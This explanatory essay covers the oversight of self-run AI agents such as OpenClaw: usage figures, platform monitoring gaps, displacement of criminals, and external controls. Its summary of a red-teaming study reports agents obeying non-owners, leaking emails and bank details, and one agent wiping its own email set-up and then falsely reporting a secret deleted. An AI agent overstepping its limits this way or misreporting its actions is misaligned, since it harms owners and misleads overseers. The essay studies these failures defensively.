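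OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent popular with individuals. Its owner sends it instructions through a messaging app, and it can read files, run commands and send emails. By default, it also wakes every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing. The owner chooses the model. According to 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026), the installer for version 2.0, released in August, first looks for an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, access keys or local models. If the owner uses a subscription or key from a model developer, that developer still receives most of the agent's work.

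Ollama, a free program, runs public-weight models on the user's own hardware, so no developer receives the requests. But many companies sell hosted access to these models, and those companies receive every request.

| Set-up | Model developer | Cloud host | Tool providers and websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework on company servers, commercial model | Requests, tool calls and reported results | The account and network traffic, if the servers are rented | Their own part |
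| OpenClaw at home, commercial model | The same, under the owner's account | None involved | Their own part |
| Open model on a rented server | Nothing | The account and network traffic | Their own part |
| Open model at home | Nothing | None involved | Their own part |
| Open model at home, local files only | Nothing | None involved | Nothing |

Even a fully local agent preparing the quarterly report would query the database and send an email through a provider. The last row is the only one in which nobody outside can see anything, for example when a thief uses an agent at home to sort an already stolen customer table.

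### How common are self-run agents?

Nobody seems to have published what share of agent runs are hosted, self-run with a commercial model, or fully local. The available figures are counts of organisations, tokens or machines.

Netskope, which sells security software, reported in July that 75% of organisations used Claude Code and 58% used Codex, up from less than 1% a year earlier. Both usually run on the user's machine but call the developer's model. Ollama was used by 41% of organisations, compared with 33% in the 2025 figures that Electronics Media's *Netskope Threat Labs* reproduces. An organisation can appear in all three groups, and one employee testing Ollama may count as much as a whole department using it. The nearest figure for hosted agents is the 92% of organisations that used an AI platform, but this includes companies that only call a model.

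Self-run agents also heavily use models served by others. OpenRouter (2026), which passes requests on to many companies' models, listed OpenClaw as its largest app this spring, with 822 billion tokens, followed by the coding agent Kilo Code with 302 billion. The list covers only apps that agree to tracking, and the data in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) exclude requests sent directly to developers. Tunguz, an investor, calculated in June that open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens in a comparison of open and closed models on OpenRouter. All of these tokens passed through a hosted service, so none came from local use.

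Scans of the internet give very different totals for OpenClaw:

- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 copies on 31 January by searching for the title of the program's control page.
- CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives 135,000 for February, from the security firm SecurityScorecard, and 63,070 for 31 March, from a broader Censys search.
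- *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March.

These scans find only copies that their owners have made reachable from the internet, which they aren't by default. If an owner closes the connection, the copy drops out of the count but the agent keeps running, so the fall after February doesn't show that fewer people were using OpenClaw.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study done with Censys, found 175,108 computers running Ollama over 293 days of scanning, 36% of which appeared only once. About 48% of all the computers advertised that their models could call tools, which doesn't mean that anyone was running an agent on them.

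These figures suggest that model developers can see much more self-run activity than hosting platforms can. They don't reveal how much is fully local.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) examines what goes wrong when nobody closely supervises a self-run agent. The study gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, chat access, long-term memory and virtual machines. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail.

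The paper describes eleven cases of failure. In one, someone who didn't own the agent asked it to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still on the email provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the email software.

The same agent gave another outsider a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine emails unrelated to that person. A second agent disclosed its owner's bank details. Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, and one of them set up a background task with no end date.

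Five further cases went better. The agents refused, for example, to forge an email's sender or spread malicious instructions to other agents.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, so their study gives no failure rates. It also has no hosted agents for comparison. The researchers deliberately gave the agents unrestricted command access, and OpenClaw was still an early and unreliable product. The failures still matter to ordinary users, because in most of them an honest owner's agent obeyed the wrong person or did far more than the situation required. A runtime operator could easily have noticed a nine-day conversation, but to recognise the email disclosures as wrong, it would have needed to know whose instructions the agent should follow.

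Users have complained about similar problems. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified 521 weaknesses from Reddit posts and software bug reports about OpenClaw. The largest group, at 35.3%, concerned access, such as overly broad permissions.

### A hosted platform with few controls

Moving an agent to a platform doesn't guarantee that anyone will supervise it. In early 2026, Dey and Viradecha's *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* examined Agentverse, Fetch.ai's agent-hosting service, which also keeps a public registry of more than 36,000 agents. The paper catalogued 204 documented functions and tested each category.

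They list eight security and governance gaps in Agentverse. The platform had no way to limit what an individual agent could access, no rules engine, no content filter and no isolation between agents. All agents under one account shared the same stored passwords. The only record of an agent's actions was a short log in which new entries replaced old ones, and the platform sent no alerts about unusual behaviour. If the quarterly-report agent ran there and emailed the customer table to a stranger, the deployer might find no trace of it a month later.

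Dey and Viradecha worked from outside Fetch.ai, so they could have missed its internal monitoring. Agentverse also lets anyone register without approval, and their findings about it are weak evidence about Google's or Microsoft's services, which offer many of the controls they found missing. Still, a law that treated hosted agents as supervised would misclassify those on Agentverse.

### Would strict rules just move the criminals?

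Critics of platform rules argue that criminals will switch to agents they run themselves, while honest customers stay and undergo the checks. Ansari reviews several versions of this displacement argument, including Gomes's claim that restricting open models without also controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

A simple calculation shows when displacement would make matters worse. Suppose a platform has 100,000 customers, 20 of them criminals, and its monitoring normally stops 40% of criminals. A strict identity check drives 15 of the 20 away. The platform would otherwise have stopped six of those 15, so the check helps only if more than six give up crime altogether. If $g$ is the share of displaced criminals who give up, $c$ the share the platform would have stopped, and $m$ the share of those still active whom someone else stops, the check reduces harm when

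$$g + (1-g)m > c$$

With $c = 40\%$ and nobody else watching, $g$ has to exceed 40%. If the criminals still rent a commercial model and its developer stops 20% of them, $g$ only has to exceed 25%. These figures are invented, but they show that a visible check can do more harm than quiet monitoring if most of the people it deters move elsewhere.

Honest users have no reason to leave a platform over rules that prevent accidents, such as a check that stops an agent from deleting a database. Passport checks and data retention, however, could push a hobbyist or a law firm towards a self-run agent with fewer safeguards. Displacing honest users in this way may be the more serious harm.

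Another reply is that hosted services are better and easier to use. *Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) describes a start-up that tried to replace Claude and Codex with local models, but kept the commercial agents for complex tasks because it found the local models too slow and not capable enough. *AgBench* (2026) found that local-only agents fell further behind cloud-based ones when handling more work at once. Stronger open models need expensive hardware, and the company set-up with GLM used four Nvidia B200 chips. Criminals face the same trade-off. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that an attacker in May used a commercial coding assistant to coordinate about a dozen agents that wrote and tested malware, and later deployed ransomware.

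Someone can run OpenClaw at home and still use Claude, so the quality of commercial models keeps criminals where the model's developer can see them, but doesn't keep them on a hosted platform. Platforms have to rely on convenience for that, and this advantage is shrinking as self-hosted agents become easier to install.

The remaining reply is that making crime harder is worthwhile even if some criminals adapt. Older crackdowns on hosting and payments give this some support:

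- In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled networks of spam-sending computers. Spam worldwide fell by about two thirds, then recovered within roughly four months.
- In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 websites that sold attacks for knocking other sites offline. Researchers led by Ben Collier measured about a third fewer attacks for at least ten weeks.
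- A 2011 study led by Kirill Levchenko found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replicas and software it examined. Sellers could replace a web address within hours, but finding a new bank took much longer.

Displacement did occur in the first two cases, but it took time and was incomplete for at least a while. Anyone can copy agent software for free, which makes it easier to replace than a hosting company, so a rule aimed only at platforms would probably have a shorter effect. The payment study suggests looking for something that criminals can't replace as easily.

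### What can still stop a self-run agent?

Someone who runs an open model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, but Ansari notes that controls outside the platform can remain in place. If the agent uses a commercial model, the developer can also refuse the agent's requests. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, the company serving Kimi K2.5 repeatedly cut off an agent's answers about Hong Kong politics, and the owner saw only "unknown error". Developers can therefore restrict agents that run on private machines, including for purposes the owners would reject.

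Restricting credentials is the most widely useful control. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that OpenClaw needs access to its owner's accounts before it can act on the owner's behalf. A company could give an agent that writes quarterly reports a login that expires after an hour and returns only totals. The agent then couldn't leak the customer table on any runtime, even if it followed malicious instructions on a web page. The same limits would apply to anyone who stole the login.

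Banks and payment companies can cap an agent's spending or require a person to confirm large transfers. Cryptocurrency transfers are harder to reverse than card payments. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), at AISI, worked with the Bank of England to develop a way to anticipate where such safeguards might be needed. Stein tracked public tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The number of MCP servers (programs that offer these tools) able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The data show how often people downloaded tools, but not whether agents then used them, and they exclude private tools.

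Cloud hosts can shut down a rented server even if they don't know what the agent on it is doing. About half of the 63,070 OpenClaw copies in the March scan were on servers of the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. SentinelLABS attributed 32% of the Ollama machines it studied to the largest cloud companies and another 32% to telecom and home networks, where often nobody can intervene in the same way. It couldn't classify the networks of another 16%.

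The services that agents call can protect themselves whichever runtime an agent uses. A database can limit how many rows one login may export, and a storage company can keep deleted files for a week. But some services lack even basic protection. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) reports that thousands of these servers let anyone connect without credentials.

Services also can't count on knowing when an agent is using them. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they surveyed don't identify themselves as AI to outsiders by default. It is safer for a service to limit the dangerous action itself, whoever requests it. People then face the same limits, so an analyst who needs the full customer table for an audit may have to wait for someone to approve the export.
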